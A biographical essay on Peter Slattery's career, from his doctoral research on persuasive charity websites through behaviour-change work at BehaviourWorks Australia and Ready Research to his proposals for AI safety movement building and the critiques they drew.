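# Peter Slattery: from behavioural science and Ready Research to MIT FutureTech

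## Training in psychology and information systems, and research on persuasion

Peter Slattery is a researcher at MIT FutureTech, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that studies progress in computing and AI and its effects. He leads the AI Risk Repository, a public database of AI risks, but his doctorate was about how charity websites get people to volunteer and donate. A large part of his work on AI risk is collecting other people's definitions and sorting them into one scheme, which he had already done for the concept of persuasion.

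Slattery trained in behavioural science and information systems. Behavioural science studies why people act as they do and how to change their behaviour. Information systems studies how people and organisations use information technology. Its departments are often in business schools, and its researchers tend to focus more on how systems affect their users than on how to build them. Slattery has also long been active in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good.

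Slattery lists three degrees on his LinkedIn profile. He took a BSc in applied psychology at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, with a dissertation on how better instructions and contentious subject matter affect people's reasoning from premises to conclusions. He then earned a master's in information systems, with first class honours, at University College Cork. He received his PhD in the same field from the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney in 2016.

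In Money on the Mind's *Interview with Peter Slattery*, Slattery traces his interest in combining psychology and technology to a Christmas present from his mother. It was a book on the principles of persuasion by Robert Cialdini, a psychologist known for cataloguing the techniques that make people say yes to requests. Slattery left it unread for several years because he found business boring as a teenager. When he did read it, he enjoyed it but didn't know what to do with it. During the master's, he began to think about technology's growing power to distribute information, and had an idea: "what if I used new communication technologies to persuade for good?" He told this story years later and may have tidied it up, but the thesis fits it closely.

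That thesis, *Explaining How Websites Are Used to Encourage Volunteering and Philanthropy*, is about prosocial behaviour, the psychologists' term for acts that benefit others. In the opening chapter, Slattery pointed out that charities rely on websites but hardly anyone had studied what makes those websites work. He then worked out what persuasion means (chapter 2), interviewed people about volunteering websites (chapter 3) and tested whether the interview findings predict what people do (chapter 4). Each of these chapters corresponds to a journal article that he wrote as first author with Richard Vidgen and Patrick Finnegan, both professors at UNSW Business School.

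### Settling what persuasion means

The counterpart to chapter 2 was the second to last to appear, four years after the PhD. In *Persuasion*, Slattery, Vidgen and Finnegan (2020) observed that information systems researchers constantly examine how technology changes attitudes and behaviour, yet rarely draw on the much older literature about persuasion. They thought this weakened the researchers' explanations and isolated the field, since persuasion scholars in other fields will not find papers that never mention persuasion. They suggested that researchers probably neglect this literature because it is vast and its own specialists disagree about what the word "persuasion" covers.

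This kind of disagreement causes practical problems. If one researcher counts only successful attempts as persuasion and another also counts failures, nobody can sensibly compare their results. Citing earlier work on method, Slattery and colleagues argued that imprecise concepts make it harder to compare studies, build on earlier findings, and improve the concepts themselves. Their solution was a common frame of reference, a shared set of definitions and categories drawn from scattered literature that lets people discuss a subject in the same terms.

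They searched the literature twice. For persuasion research in general, they used a hermeneutic search, in which each round of reading guides the next. They began with nine authoritative books, including one by Cialdini, followed leads from these, and stopped when new texts cited only work they had already read. This method suits a field whose scope the searcher does not yet know, but other people are unlikely to be able to repeat the search exactly.

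For information systems, they could search the literature systematically. They searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of articles in 53 highly ranked journals and three major conferences for any word beginning with "persu". The search returned 186 articles. They excluded articles that did not use the concept substantively, came from outlets not on their list, or were neither research articles nor reviews, which left 100. They then searched the full text of these for "persua", copied out the models and definitions they found, and noted whom each author had cited and from what discipline.

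Only 13 of the 100 articles defined persuasion, and five of those cited no source for the definition. One defined it as an inappropriate request that appeals to emotion, and another as the skilful and ethical use of logic and credibility. The team compared the definitions using criteria that the communication scholars John Seiter and Robert Gass had drawn from the persuasion literature, splitting one of them to make six. Under these criteria, persuasion must happen between people, be intentional, succeed, use symbols such as language, leave the target aware of it, and leave the target free to refuse. No definition clearly met more than three of the criteria, and five required persuasion to succeed.

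The articles also used related terms inconsistently. Ninety-five mentioned influence, which some treated as broader than persuasion, some as narrower and some as the same thing. The articles used models more consistently. Thirty-six drew on the Elaboration Likelihood Model, according to which people process a message either quickly and superficially or slowly and thoroughly. The team saw no need for information systems researchers to change how they used models.

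Slattery and colleagues changed Gass and Seiter's broad definition of persuasion in two ways. They dropped the condition that persuasion happens within a communication context, because software can change behaviour just by making it easier. They also replaced "persons" with "agents", because researchers had come to treat technology as a source of persuasion in its own right. Under their definition, persuasion happens when one or more agents set about creating, reinforcing, modifying or extinguishing beliefs, attitudes, intentions, motivations or behaviours.

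They extended Harold Lasswell's 1948 model of communication to describe particular kinds of persuasion. Lasswell had divided communication into source, content, channel, receiver and effect. They replaced content with "method", which also covers procedures such as making a big request and then a smaller one. They also added how the receiver processes the information, an idea that Lasswell's model predates, and the context, since the same appeal may work differently in a church and in private. Researchers can use the resulting seven variables to describe any type of persuasion and compare it with others.

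The last and least convincing part of the frame ranks the neighbouring concepts. The team classed influence, rhetoric, coercion, propaganda and compliance gaining (getting people to do something by asking them directly) as sub-types of persuasion. They had found the literature about evenly divided on how to rank influence, so they chose an order for consistency, which is a reasonable convention but not a finding. The case for including coercion is weaker. Several articles in their own sample define persuasive systems as working "without using coercion or deception", and a definition that counts threats as persuasion doesn't help anyone judge whether a website treats its visitors fairly.

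The team did not want the frame to be used to criticise or constrain researchers, and hoped that others would "consider and contest" it. One reason is that information systems borrows theories from many disciplines, and a compulsory vocabulary would remove some of that variety. They also acknowledged that a text search misses discussions of persuasion that use another term, and that they may have treated some sentences as definitions when the writers did not intend them that way.

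### What makes people volunteer and give

In Chapter 3, Slattery studied how visitors perceive live websites. He used the repertory grid interview, a technique that the psychologist George Kelly devised in the 1950s to draw out people's own distinctions rather than ones the researcher supplies. Typically, the interviewer shows a person three examples and asks how two of them are alike and differ from the third. The answer, such as "trustworthy" versus "dubious", becomes a scale on which the person rates all the examples. Follow-up questions bring out why the distinction matters. Slattery's examples were six volunteering websites.

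In a 2014 conference paper, *Persuasion in Prosocial Domains*, he, Finnegan, Vidgen and their UNSW colleague Lesley Land reported early findings that ease of use, trust and positive emotion were important in persuading users to volunteer. For the finished study, *Creating compassion* (2019), Slattery, Finnegan and Vidgen interviewed forty people, each of whom visited and compared all six sites. Their model has eighteen elements. Ten are features of a site, including factual content, personal stories, visual media and recognition from outside. Seven are perceptions that these features create in the visitor: ease of use, aesthetics, information quality, trust, argument strength, positive affect and negative affect (affect means felt emotion). The last is a motive, egoism.

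Egoism here means wanting to help because helping improves one's own well-being. It was the most common motive in the interviews, according to *Altruism that really clicks*, a summary by BehaviourWorks Australia, the Monash University group where Slattery was by then working. Some participants talked about empathy or a sense of responsibility. Designers of online shops would least expect negative affect to matter. Slattery points out in UNSW BusinessThink's *Clarion call* that compassion, sadness or guilt can motivate visitors to help, whereas such feelings generally don't motivate shoppers to buy. Trust also matters more than it does in online shopping, because a shopper knows roughly what happens after placing an order, whereas a donor to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets, may wonder how, where and when the nets will arrive.

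Forty interviews can show which considerations people have in mind, but they are a poor guide to how much each one matters, and a participant can easily say they intend to volunteer without doing it. So for chapter 4 Slattery tried to predict behaviour from the seven perceptions. In *Winning heads and hearts?*, Slattery, Vidgen and Finnegan (2021) used the websites of Amnesty International, the human rights organisation, and Casa Guatemala, a children's charity. After participants had used a site, the researchers recorded how they perceived it and any volunteering or giving that followed.

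The analysis rests on a structural model, a set of hypothesised paths from the perceptions to the behaviour, with an extra term for the interaction between positive and negative affect. The extra term matters. In simplified form, the emotional part of such a model is

b₁P + b₂N + b₃PN

where P and N are the strength of positive and negative emotion. Without the last term, the model can only add the two emotions together. With it, the effect of one more unit of positive emotion is b₁ + b₃N, so if b₃ is negative, each emotion eats into the effect of the other.

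Both the perceived strength of the argument (the head) and emotion (the heart) motivated prosocial behaviour, but emotion was more effective. Positive and negative emotions worked about equally well, but feeling both at once was ineffective. A charity applying this finding directly would appeal to either hope or sadness, but not both.

The finding should probably not be taken so literally, because two websites are a thin basis for a rule about charity websites in general. The perceptions are also the participants' own, and people already inclined to give may be more easily moved. But the study did look at what people did. Hui, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Influence on Emerging Adults’ Prosocial Behavior*, reviewed research on people aged 18 to 35 and criticised most of the literature for relying on what participants say they would do. They recommend letting participants donate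 from what they earn by taking part, so that wealth does not decide the outcome, and cite the 2021 study among those that support this. They also suggest that mixed feelings might fail because processing two conflicting emotions takes effort, which leaves less capacity for deciding to help. This explanation is plausible, but they put it together after the fact from other research.

### Collaboreat and effective altruism

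During his doctorate, Slattery also worked part-time on Collaboreat, a company he co-founded in Sydney and stayed with for five and a half years. It began as a platform for exchanging food and food-related activities and later became a comparison site for prepared meals and meal kits, covering more than 200 services across Australia. Slattery says it had several thousand users a week at its peak and small revenues from affiliate marketing (commission on the customers it referred). The founders declined two funding proposals because they hoped to grow on their own money until they could negotiate from a better position, but they never reached that point. He attributes the failure to several challenges, including doing a PhD at the same time and an immigration policy that prevented him from staying in the country to work on the business.

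He was both chief executive and head of marketing. He says the lessons included "the inapplicability of academic research to most practical settings" and the importance of lean methods, which means trying things cheaply before building them properly, and of access to technical resources and funding. His thesis was meant to be useful to charities, though, and his own papers are a partial exception to his remark about research. Jayne Cravens, who writes for people who manage volunteers, wrote in Coyote Communications' *Research Explaining How Websites Encourage Volunteering & Philanthropy* (2016) that two of his conference papers were "worth at least a skim". Luke Freeman, a board member of the charity Effective Altruism Australia, told UNSW BusinessThink that the interview study "almost reads like a checklist". Freeman added that it left open how much each item matters, and that charities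 could find out by running two versions of a page and comparing the donations.

Freeman and Slattery had worked together on a project for Effective Altruism Australia, for which Slattery designed the research. Slattery also helped to set up the charity and spent three years on its team. He says it has raised more than $10 million for programmes in the developing world, though his share in that is unknown. He was an organiser for EA groups at UNSW, in the city of Sydney and in Ireland, and led the marketing for a national EA conference in 2019. For eleven months he did small consulting jobs in web design, fundraising and surveys for clients including the Against Malaria Foundation, GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. At Macquarie University in Sydney he developed two seminars for a student leadership programme,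 one on effective altruism and one on the ethics and practice of persuasion.

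## Applied research at BehaviourWorks Australia and the founding of Ready Research

In late 2017 Slattery joined BehaviourWorks Australia, a research enterprise within Monash University's Sustainable Development Institute. It studies how to change behaviour and does contract research for governments and other organisations. According to its *COVID-19 media outreach*, it is the largest university-based unit of its kind in Australia. Slattery's work changed a good deal during his more than six and a half years at Monash.

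Slattery began as an embedded researcher and consultant in two New South Wales government offices in Sydney, working mostly on environmental behaviour. He says on his LinkedIn profile that he learned a lot there about how governments make decisions, but that he "lacked the background, patience and project management skills to thrive in these environments". After about a year he moved to rapid reviews of published evidence, which gave him a wider range of topics and more freedom to start projects. His BehaviourWorks Australia staff profile lists health, diet, social inclusion, climate adaptation and waste reduction. He also worked on a research database, on hackathons, and on a toolkit for organisations that want to extend a successful behaviour change programme to more people.

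From late 2021, Slattery focused on communicating the unit's research through its website and social media, and his last role there was senior communications officer. Habit Weekly, a behavioural science newsletter, named him the best content creator of 2021. It also named BehaviourWorks its organisation of the year, an award Slattery credits to his communications work.

### A volunteer research group

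The staff profile also says that he set up Ready Research out of an interest in moving knowledge from research into practice and research needs from practice to researchers. In a profile in *The EA Behavioral Science Newsletter #7 (December 2022)*, Alexander Saeri says that he founded the group with Slattery and Michael Noetel in 2019. They first called it the Rapid Effective Action Development Initiative, or READI. The date fits the group's first project, for which the team began searching the literature in July 2019.

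Saeri has a PhD in social psychology from the University of Queensland and had worked at BehaviourWorks since 2018. Noetel had been a performance psychologist who helped athletes perform under pressure and company boards make decisions in crisis exercises. He then moved into academic research for reasons connected with effective altruism. Emily Grundy, who soon became one of the most active members, was at Deakin University in 2020 and later joined BehaviourWorks.

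The group relied on volunteers. For the first project, it recruited people who were interested in the topic and trained them in research methods and writing. It also set up an advisory group of charity experts, who commented on the research plan and on where and how to publicise the findings. People who wanted to lead a project, supervise one or get research experience could add their details to a database of collaborators.

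By June 2022 the group had changed its name to Ready Research and was starting to look less like a volunteer project. Its entry on EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, originally described it as "a group of volunteers who conduct behaviour science research". A December 2022 version instead listed "research, training, and communication services", though Slattery still called it a group of volunteers on his LinkedIn profile.

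Ready Research now has a consulting team and a separate academic arm at the University of Queensland, which Noetel leads. Noetel still used an Australian Catholic University address in 2022, so the academic arm probably started later. Its members plan their work with Scrum, a method from software development that divides work into short cycles, and use the programming language R and the code-sharing site GitHub so that others can check their analyses. Slattery spent ten months as a research fellow at the university, developing a course on skills for doing good.

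### The pledge experiment and the COVID-19 survey

In early March 2020 Slattery was co-leading Stand Against Corona, a website where people pledged to wash their hands, cover their mouths, stay home, and phone or video-call vulnerable people. The volunteer behavioural scientists, marketers and health experts who had built the site also used it to run a field experiment. For two and a half weeks, visitors saw different versions of the appeal. One stressed self-preservation, another stressed loved ones, a third was a "combo", and a fourth was the control.

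More than 2,500 people took the pledge. Visitors who saw the self-preservation message were significantly less likely to pledge than those who saw the control, and the other two messages made no significant difference. This result is a reason for caution about appeals to self-interest, which the interviews for his thesis might suggest would work, since the most common motive for volunteering was that helping improves one's own well-being. Avoiding infection is a different kind of self-interest, though. The experiment also measured only pledging, and people who pledge to stay home may still go out.

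As the virus kept spreading, Slattery changed his approach. In Monash Lens' *SCRUB project digs deep into people's COVID-related behaviours* (2020), he explained that governments were putting out a lot of information and needed to know how different groups were responding to it. He proposed a repeated survey, the Survey of COVID-19 Responses to Understand Behaviour (SCRUB), which began as a READI project. Slattery says he came up with the idea and started it. Monash Lens says he founded it with Saeri, Noetel and Grundy, and that he and Saeri were the lead researchers. BehaviourWorks Australia's *Survey of COVID-19 Responses to Understand Behaviour* names Saeri as the leader of the Australian team.

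The team revised the questions for each wave in response to policymakers' feedback and changes in the pandemic. It put the results on a public dashboard, shared the data and code, and sent officials a report. Slattery told Monash Lens that the team was trying to focus on practical impact "rather than optimise our work for publications". According to BehaviourWorks Australia's *Covid-19 SCRUB survey waves 1 and 2*, the Monash Sustainable Development Institute paid for the second wave, in April and May 2020, and the Victorian Government was to fund the later ones.

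Slattery reports 21 waves over 15 months (Saeri says 18) and more than 50,000 completed surveys in more than 40 countries. Only a little over 3,000 responses came from outside Australia, or roughly 75 per country. Within Australia, the sampling seems to have improved as funding arrived. In May 2020 the team was still recruiting partly through email and social media, which tends to reach people who resemble the researchers' contacts. Later rounds aimed for 1,000 Victorians and 700 other Australians, representative by age, gender and whether they lived in a city.

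Some of the results were specific enough for a government to act on. In May 2020, 46% of people who weren't regularly staying home said one reason was that others weren't either, and 35% of those who weren't regularly washing their hands said they forgot. A reminder might help people who forget, but those who think nobody else is staying home probably need to hear how many others are. The survey also found that 56% of respondents used COVIDSafe, the government's contact-tracing app, only sometimes, rarely or never. Slattery said young people's low uptake was "a big surprise".

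In later waves, Slattery's most visible contribution was writing up results for the public. In *SCRUB COVID-19 Survey Wave 7*, Grundy, Mangiarulo and Slattery used August 2020 data to dispute claims that Australians were becoming complacent about the rules. In *SCRUB findings round 9*, Slattery and Grundy summarised the following month's data, which covered attitudes to a vaccine and long-term restrictions. Slattery says the media mentioned SCRUB more than 200 times.

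He also says that it had a significant impact on government policy, and he told Money on the Mind that it was probably his proudest accomplishment. Monash University's *Survey of COVID-19 Responses to Understand Behaviour (SCRUB)* states that the findings circulated throughout the Victorian Government to support its policy responses, and Monash Lens reported that the government was using them. But both statements come from the university that ran the survey, and neither identifies a decision that the survey changed. The best evidence of impact is probably that the government kept paying for new waves for over a year. Officials presumably found the results useful, but we don't know what they would have done without them.

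SCRUB's value to researchers is easier to show. Melbourne made masks compulsory in July 2020, and Scott, Saul and colleagues (2021) studied the effects in *The introduction of a mandatory mask policy...* Three days before the rule began, 44% of SCRUB respondents said they wore a mask often or always. Four days after, 100% said they always did. There cannot have been many respondents from one city on one day, so the 100% is surely not exact. But the researchers also counted masks in images of public places, and found a rise from about 43% to 97%. This agreement is reassuring, because people may exaggerate how well they obey a new rule.

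Saeri and Grundy co-wrote the paper, but Slattery did not. The study evaluated a rule the government had already introduced, so it is not evidence that SCRUB influenced the decision. Another paper, *Associations of the Initial COVID-19 Lockdown on Self-Reported Happiness and Worry about Developing Loneliness* (2021), used 1,593 responses from May 2020 to compare rural, regional and urban communities.

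### What gets people to donate

READI's first project examined what makes people give money to charity, a question close to the subject of Slattery's doctorate. Saeri led it and Slattery was the second author. Researchers in marketing, economics and psychology had studied donating, and many of their studies had already been reviewed, so the team did a meta-review, which gathers and compares existing reviews instead of individual studies. This let a group of volunteers cover far more research than they could have read study by study.

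An early summary, *What works to promote charitable donations?* (2020), covered 14 reviews with 985 primary studies and 1,510,996 people. The team then searched again and published *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?* (Saeri, Slattery and colleagues, 2022), which covers 21 reviews, 1,339 studies and more than 2.1 million people.

The team registered its plan publicly before starting and searched four databases. It screened 2,294 titles and abstracts and then 60 full texts. Two people judged each one and settled disagreements by discussion. The team included only reviews that reported on donations of money and described their search well enough for others to repeat it.

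Fifteen of the 21 reviews contained a meta-analysis, a statistical average of the results of several studies. The team converted these averages to a common scale, the correlation coefficient r, on which 0 means no effect and 1 is the maximum. It then averaged them again in what it called a meta-meta-analysis, allowing for variation within and between reviews.

The overall effect was small (r = 0.08, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.12). In his *Research Summary* (2022), Slattery explained to charities that a technique picked at random would lead about one person in 21 to donate or to donate more. But the techniques differed so much in their effects that the average is a poor estimate for any one of them.

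| Technique | Effect on donations (r) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking for an odd sum, such as 17 cents | 0.27 | 0.19 to 0.35 |
| Letting people see others give | 0.22 | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| Having others observe the donor | 0.15 | 0.11 to 0.20 |
| Describing one identifiable beneficiary | 0.13 | 0.08 to 0.17 |
| Matching donations | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.17 |
| Making a large request, then a smaller one | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.12 |
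| Saying "even a penny will help" (total raised) | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 |

The team thought the evidence was most robust for emphasising individual beneficiaries, making donations visible, describing what a donation achieves, and tax deductibility. It left out requests for unusual sums, which have the largest effect in the table. These requests seem to work by making people stop and ask why. But the largest request in any of the experiments was $3, and Saeri and colleagues doubted whether asking for $1,017 would work better than asking for $1,000.

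Matching has the opposite problem. The summary lists it among the things that didn't work, although its estimated effect is the same as the overall average. The interval around that estimate includes zero, so a fairer conclusion is that the experiments didn't settle whether matching works.

The 2020 summary recommended the "even a penny" technique because it leads more people to donate. When a reader asked about total donations, the reply was that they came out about the same, since the average gift gets smaller. The published paper accordingly says that the total benefit is negligible. Slattery's 2022 summary still suggests asking for very small amounts as a way to start a conversation, which a fundraiser could easily take as advice on raising more money.

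The headline numbers also need some care. The figure of 1,339 studies adds up the counts listed for each review, so a study that appears in two reviews counts twice. Of the 2.1 million people, 1.4 million come from one review of tax deductibility. That review found that each dollar of tax deduction led to an extra $1.44 in donations, but the team couldn't convert this to r, so the average effect excludes two-thirds of the participants. Most of the remaining participants come from a review of being observed.

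A third of the studies come from a review of dictator games, laboratory exercises in which one person receives some money and can give part of it to someone else. These exercises are very different from a charity appeal. None of the 21 reviews followed best-practice recommendations, and Saeri and colleagues say they are not certain that their estimate reflects the true effect. They pooled the evidence carefully, but it was often poor. The paper is more useful to charities as a list of things to test than as a forecast of how much they will raise.

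*Most efficient message framing to promote charitable giving*, a later review on the EA Forum, treats the team's review of reviews as its most important source. Saeri has pointed out that the team missed any effect nobody had yet reviewed, because it included only reviews.

Grundy led a second meta-review, *Interventions that influence animal-product consumption* (2022), which Slattery again co-authored. The team screened 11,989 papers and found 18 relevant reviews. Too few of these reported effect sizes for the planned meta-meta-analysis, so the team instead counted how many results pointed in each direction. Ten of 11 estimates suggested that telling people about the environmental impact of meat reduces how much of it they eat. Counting results this way can show that an intervention probably works, but not how large its effect is.

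### The philanthropy database and the newsletter

Slattery told Money on the Mind that he had stopped believing he could have nearly as much impact alone as through the people he influenced, and that he had been keen on "nudging the nudgers" ever since. In much of his other work in these years, he tried to get research to people who could use it.

The year after the first donations summary, Slattery offered just under 1,000 records of research on charitable giving as a free download in *Announcing and seeking feedback on the READI philanthropy database project* (2021). The records came mostly from his own collection, READI's review and a fundraising database kept by the economist David Reinstein. He estimated that starting his PhD with something similar would have saved him 20 to 200 hours, or more.

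The file was very basic. He suggested tagging every paper with terms from a fixed list, so that a person designing an animal welfare website could select "website" and "animals" to find the relevant evidence. He also suggested a "living review", which the team would update with new papers about once a year, so that organisations could read the main findings without searching the database. He gave himself three months to test demand against targets such as visits, downloads and supportive comments before deciding whether to spend more time on it.

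Slattery did not expect charity staff to use the file. He thought they would benefit more from the short social media posts he was writing about individual papers, and admitted that workshops would be more effective than either but would cost much more. The feedback roughly matched his expectations. One charity director would not use the database personally but might pass it to a researcher, while another rated both the database and the posts very useful.

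A behavioural scientist raised the more basic objection that research on persuading people to switch to more effective charities was scarce, so running new experiments might do more good than synthesising old ones. Slattery defended a broad database, arguing that much of the research on ordinary giving also applies to effective giving and that a general resource would reach more people. Another researcher supported synthesis because some relevant results were unpublished or buried in appendices.

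The objection seems right about effective giving specifically. READI's own review had found that field trials and effective philanthropy were widely overlooked, and tagging existing research doesn't produce new experiments. But a good collection can show where the gaps are, and it took far fewer resources to build than a programme of field trials would. Slattery offered to hand the project to someone with more time. By his last update, he had signed up 25 decision-makers for a single newsletter issue to see whether it was worth the effort, and was considering merging the work with similar projects.

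Slattery's other newsletter, the EA Behavioral Science Newsletter, lasted longer. It collects papers, forum posts, jobs, funding and events for behavioural researchers interested in effective altruism. He founded it and produced it with help from volunteers, including Kai Windle, a co-author of the donations review. It had 731 subscribers in December 2022. When it became a sister publication of Habit Weekly the following March, it had 850, according to *The EA Behavioral Science Newsletter #8 (March 2023)*. By June it had 969, and on average 57% of them opened each issue, Slattery reported in the ninth edition. He was looking for a volunteer project manager by then, and produced the eleventh edition, in December 2023, with Timothy Caballero. He has since stepped down as the newsletter's lead.

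## The move into AI risk, 2022 to 2023

In his last years at BehaviourWorks, Slattery came to believe that handling AI well was society's most important challenge. AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI from causing serious harm or human extinction, was still small, and its best-known researchers were mostly machine learning specialists. Slattery was not, but he had organised effective altruism groups for years, so he considered doing the same kind of work, which he called movement building, for AI safety.

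He asked many people in the field what movement building should involve, and their answers varied so much that he struggled to combine them. In *A proposed approach for AI safety movement building*, the introduction to a three-part series on the EA Forum, he explained that this had convinced him to write down a framework "rather than jumping into a role". He had done much the same during his doctorate, when he built a common frame of reference for the disputed concept of persuasion.

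A grant from a programme run by FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, supported the work at first. FTX went bankrupt two weeks before the first post appeared. Slattery told readers he did not know whether he would use the money, and asked whether anyone would commit to reimbursing him if he had to repay it. He also said at the top of every post that he was not an expert and was writing to develop his views and get feedback rather than to persuade.

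### Four groups and three outcomes

In the first post, dated 25 November 2022, Slattery divided the AI safety community into four overlapping groups and compared each to a part of the US government. The differences are clearest in the questions he gave each group about interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model.

| Group | Government comparison | Its question about interpretability |
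| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategy | The executive branch | How should funders distribute money to improve it? |
| Governance | The Department of State | What is the best policy on it in a specific setting? |
| Technical | The cybersecurity agency, CISA | How can researchers make models more interpretable? |
| Movement building | The federal jobs service, USAJOBS | What does the community need to do this work better? |

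One reader, Jonathan Claybrough, saw no reason to separate strategy from governance, since people in governance were already thinking about the overall strategy. Slattery replied that he was describing the field as he found it, and that some strategic work, such as forecasting AI progress, was not about governance. Saeri asked whether the comparison meant governance organisations should defer to strategists. Slattery thought "deferring" was too strong, but said he had no well-formed opinion on how the groups should relate.

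In the second post, published on 15 December, he proposed that movement building succeeds when the community is satisfied that everyone who is relatively well suited to AI safety is working on it as efficiently as possible. He suggested tracking three outcomes: contributors, contributions and coordination. Contributors are the people making positive contributions, and an evaluator could compare the number of people in a role with the number who could be. Contributions are what those people put in, which might mean hours worked, publications or organisations started. Coordination is how well their efforts fit together, which might mean how well researchers know each other's agendas.

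He kept the last two separate rather than merging them into "productivity" because he thought that word would draw attention to whether researchers had good health and equipment, and away from whether they had mentors or knew what others were doing. He also warned that progress on all three outcomes would not necessarily make AI safer, because a larger and better organised community could still have a bad strategy.

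The third and longest post, of 22 March 2023, was about projects, the means of achieving these outcomes. A project could range from an hour of work a week to a large organisation. Movement builders help to start, sustain or scale projects, mainly by supplying people and skills. An eight-week course in machine learning, for example, needs researchers to teach it, but also people to market it, run the sessions, manage the money and measure whether it worked. Slattery concluded that people without technical training could help technical research, and should give it as much time as it could productively use. The example of the course supports this conclusion, though it is also a convenient one for someone with his background.

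He then tried to put a number on how far the community was from its potential. He guessed that it had less than 5% of its potential contributors, that these achieved less than 50% of their potential productivity, and that coordination was at less than 10% of the optimum. Multiplying the three gives

0.05 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0025

or 0.25% of the maximum impact. He called the inputs fuzzy estimates and based them largely on conversations and on his work alongside AI safety researchers. The product therefore says little more than that he saw a lot of room for improvement. It also depends on the three factors multiplying, which he assumed without arguing for it.

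### Fractional movement building

Slattery's most distinctive proposal was "fractional movement building", in which people spend part of their working time building the movement and the rest on their ordinary work. An expert might spend 10% of their time going to conferences, talking to other researchers and engineers, mentoring, and creating educational programmes. He suggested 25% to 75% for people with only a year or two of machine learning experience, since they might do more good by supporting senior researchers than by attempting hard research problems themselves.

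He gave several reasons. The field had no good textbook, and much of its most useful knowledge was held by a few experts, so even a very able newcomer needed one of them as a guide. People also tend to trust those who do the work they recommend. A lecturer who spends 20% of the job on AI safety can reach hundreds of students, and would lose that access by leaving to become a full-time movement builder. A university or company also already pays the salary, so the movement's funders don't have to.

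Slattery also had a personal reason. He worried that if he left academia and called himself a movement builder, many of his professional contacts would find it "very strange/cultish", and that he might then struggle to find other work.

Linda Linsefors, an AI safety organiser, liked the idea but said it was already normal almost everywhere. Researchers run most academic workshops, hobbyists run hobby events, and about half of the AI safety community builders Linsefors knew already worked this way. Slattery had not expected the share to be so high. If Linsefors was right, he had named and justified an existing practice, which is still useful to people deciding whether to leave their jobs.

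### The argument for a shared language, and Cale's objections

The long posts attracted few comments, so Slattery condensed his reasoning into a much shorter post. In *Please help me sense-check my assumptions...* (2023), posted on 27 March, he listed his assumptions and asked readers which were wrong. He offered up to $200 in Amazon vouchers, shared among up to ten people, for helpful feedback.

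Slattery assumed that AI safety was short of people, useful inputs and coordination, and so needed more effective movement builders. Getting them would require reducing the uncertainty about who should do what, which existed because knowledgeable people disagreed and nobody was responsible for working out what the community needed. Reducing that uncertainty would take a shared understanding of the field's context, processes, outcomes and priorities. That would require a shared language, since it is hard to survey people's priorities when they use the same words differently. Slattery thought his series provided a basic version of that language, and planned to use it to evaluate movement building or survey the community.

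Each step is a claim that one thing requires another, so the conclusion is only as strong as the weakest step. The step from too few movement builders to too much uncertainty is open to doubt, because people may also have stayed away because they could not count on being paid. Linsefors told Slattery that uncertainty about funding was a real issue, and his own grant was an example.

Yonatan Cale, who had recently spent a few months trying to form an opinion on AI safety, made three criticisms of the plan, one of which concerned its goal of growth. Cale cited *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, a post about the closure of a shared workspace for the community, as an example of the view that community building around AI safety does more harm than good. Cale did not fully endorse this view but thought it identified a real danger, and that a well-meant effort would run into it by pursuing a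 target such as "increased contributors". The danger is that some newcomers will make AI systems more powerful without making them safer, but will still be counted as progress if the measure is the number of people in the field.

Slattery answered that the critics were probably thinking of largely unsupervised recruitment. Some of what he meant by movement building, such as summarising existing work, involved no recruitment, and experts would ideally supervise all of it. Cale replied that this still did not separate good community building from bad. Slattery agreed that a shared language would not do so either, but thought people needed common concepts to discuss the question productively.

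That concession does not answer the objection. Slattery's definition of contributors specifies "positive contributions", but counting those requires first deciding which contributions are positive, and people disagree about that.

Cale then asked how Slattery would choose the experts he wanted to survey and be supervised by, since some might be making the situation worse and would say they mainly needed more staff. Slattery first said that surveying credible experts was better than ignoring them. When pressed on who counted as credible, he suggested people who had published an AI safety paper, received funding to work on AI or worked at a relevant organisation.

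These criteria show that someone works in the field but not that they have good judgement, so the people Cale was worried about could meet all of them. Slattery also asked whether it would help if readers could see only the ratings of the researchers they trusted most. This might help, but a newcomer who already knew whom to trust would need the survey less.

They also disagreed about whether the results would be useful. Slattery asked whether Cale would have liked to know that 85% of researchers recommended a particular research agenda. Cale said no, and would not have been surprised if 85% favoured advancing AI capabilities for reasons that sounded very wrong. Slattery replied that such a finding would change his mind on a lot of things and probably start an important debate. He had a point, since a survey can be worth running even if nobody should follow the majority. But he had mainly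 wanted the survey to guide action, and for that he needed a better way to choose respondents.

Finally, Cale thought a shared language was too far from the problem, and that it sounded like proposals to make a graph of all human knowledge, which almost always fail. If Slattery talked to the right experts first, they might surprise him by asking for a better editor for LaTeX, the typesetting system many scientists use, or for someone to work out how to recruit Nobel laureates. Slattery said he would happily work on LaTeX editors if that turned out to be more urgent. He also explained that "a shared language" mainly meant getting people to have the same thing in mind. If one respondent takes "movement building" to mean university camps and another includes operations and research communication, their answers are not comparable.

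This is a good argument for defining terms before a large survey. It doesn't show that the definitions should come before the first conversations, which was Cale's point about order. Slattery's doctoral interviews had started from distinctions the participants drew themselves, and he could have begun the same way here.

Linsefors was more worried about the survey succeeding, arguing that a consensus on which projects mattered most would more likely be groupthink than wisdom, and that community builders should ask which projects are good, not which ones people generally consider good. Slattery disagreed. He compared what he wanted to 80,000 Hours' career advice, which people can consult before making up their own minds, and argued that groupthink is easier to spot and challenge in survey results than in scattered comments. His answer seems reasonable for newcomers, who can't evaluate everything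 themselves, but a ranking can influence which projects get funding even if its users know its limits.

Linsefors also said that the posts were too long, that a short vocabulary list would be more useful, and that Slattery might do some ordinary movement building before trying to improve how others did it. Slattery accepted this, saying that he had done a lot for effective altruism but only a little for AI safety, and planned to do more within a few months. An anonymous respondent, impatient with the critics, complained that the community tended to meet reasonable ideas with a contrarian objection and then do nothing.

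### Ready Research's work on AI

Slattery's colleagues in Ready Research were turning to AI at the same time. The group eventually listed four major projects, three of which concerned AI safety: a survey of Australian attitudes, facilitation and training for the AI safety community, and support for policy engagement. The fourth was an online course on doing good.

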